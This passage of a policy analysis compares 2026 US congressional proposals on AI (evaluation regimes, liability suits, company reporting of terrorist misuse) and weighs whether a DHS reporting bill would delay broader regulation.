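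Other members then proposed stricter plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote one of the three, though in June she had backed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

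| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Could the government block a model? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's bill | Nothing | No | In committee |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, though companies could go to court | Talks stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Submit advanced models to evaluation | Yes | Discussion draft |
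| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Yes | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Submit advanced models to evaluation, with fewer detailed rules | Yes | Revised version released |

Some Democrats want to use the courts instead. One House draft from October would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In principle, that could let victims of an attack sue a company whose chatbot helped the attacker. They would still have to show that the chatbot made a difference, which is difficult in cases like Las Vegas.

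President Trump is an obstacle to all of these. He still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Democrats won't have enough votes in 2027 to override a veto by themselves. But his administration's position is not entirely consistent. Hashim and colleagues wrote that Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalize what the administration already does, and that a White House task force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

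These proposals wouldn't replace the annual assessment, because they concentrate on the most advanced models and mostly on catastrophic risks. An ISIS supporter can make posters with an ordinary image generator, which a regulator would have no reason to block. Even a car bomb might not count as a catastrophe, depending on the final definitions. Washington also couldn't recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. Congress would still depend on something like Scott's report, particularly for AI propaganda.

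### The middle option

Congress could also require information from companies without regulating their models. It could order each large developer to give DHS yearly figures on the accounts it closed over suspected terrorism, the cases it referred to the police and the kinds of help people asked for. Australia's regulator has already obtained similar figures from Google.

Sharing totals would be much less intrusive than sharing individual conversations, and would give DHS some idea of how many cases never reach investigators. Companies would need common definitions, because one might count every banned account and another only credible threats. A stricter law could require companies to report individual users, as they already must for apparent child sexual abuse material. That would produce better leads, but companies would tend to report too much if they faced penalties for failing to report.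 They would also report novelists, students and people who had only asked about ISIS.

Lummis was concerned about limiting innovation. Requiring companies to report totals wouldn't limit it much, but it would give them another legal obligation, and the bill might lose some Republican support.

### Whether to start with information

The practical argument for Scott's approach is that Congress can agree on it. The House committee approved the bill with no votes against, while Senate leaders couldn't agree on the terms of a broader law even though public alarm was high. The Congressional Research Service notes that reporting requirements sometimes serve as a compromise when members disagree about what to do. They can also lead to new legislation later.

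Evidence should also lead to better rules. If lawmakers had considered only the most frightening scenarios, they might have focused on biological weapons and overlooked the cell in Yemen that used Claude to write missile software. Regulators would also need figures from before a law took effect to judge whether it had worked. These are good reasons to collect information early, but not to delay other legislation until it arrives.

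Critics can reply that Congress has enough evidence already. GAO has shown that safeguards on the four most popular platforms can fail, and Anthropic says it can't rule out that its latest models would give meaningful help with dangerous biology. A count of known terrorists who used AI in 2027 wouldn't change either fact. If a future model could help a small group cause a pandemic, the government would need to test it before release, and a report on the following year's incidents would come too late.

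A senator who didn't want to regulate AI could also use Scott's bill as an excuse for delay, by voting for it and then suggesting that Congress wait for the assessment, due a year or more later. Congress might then want two or three editions before it trusted the trend, which would mean waiting until 2030 under the March timetable.

So far, no one appears to have argued publicly that Congress must wait for a DHS report on terrorists' use of AI before it regulates developers. The Senate negotiators were arguing about testing and state laws. Passing Scott's bill would probably have little effect on how soon Congress passes a law on developers. Congress could prevent any delay by passing the reporting requirement while it continues to negotiate on testing, and by stating in the bill that no other measure need wait for the first assessment.
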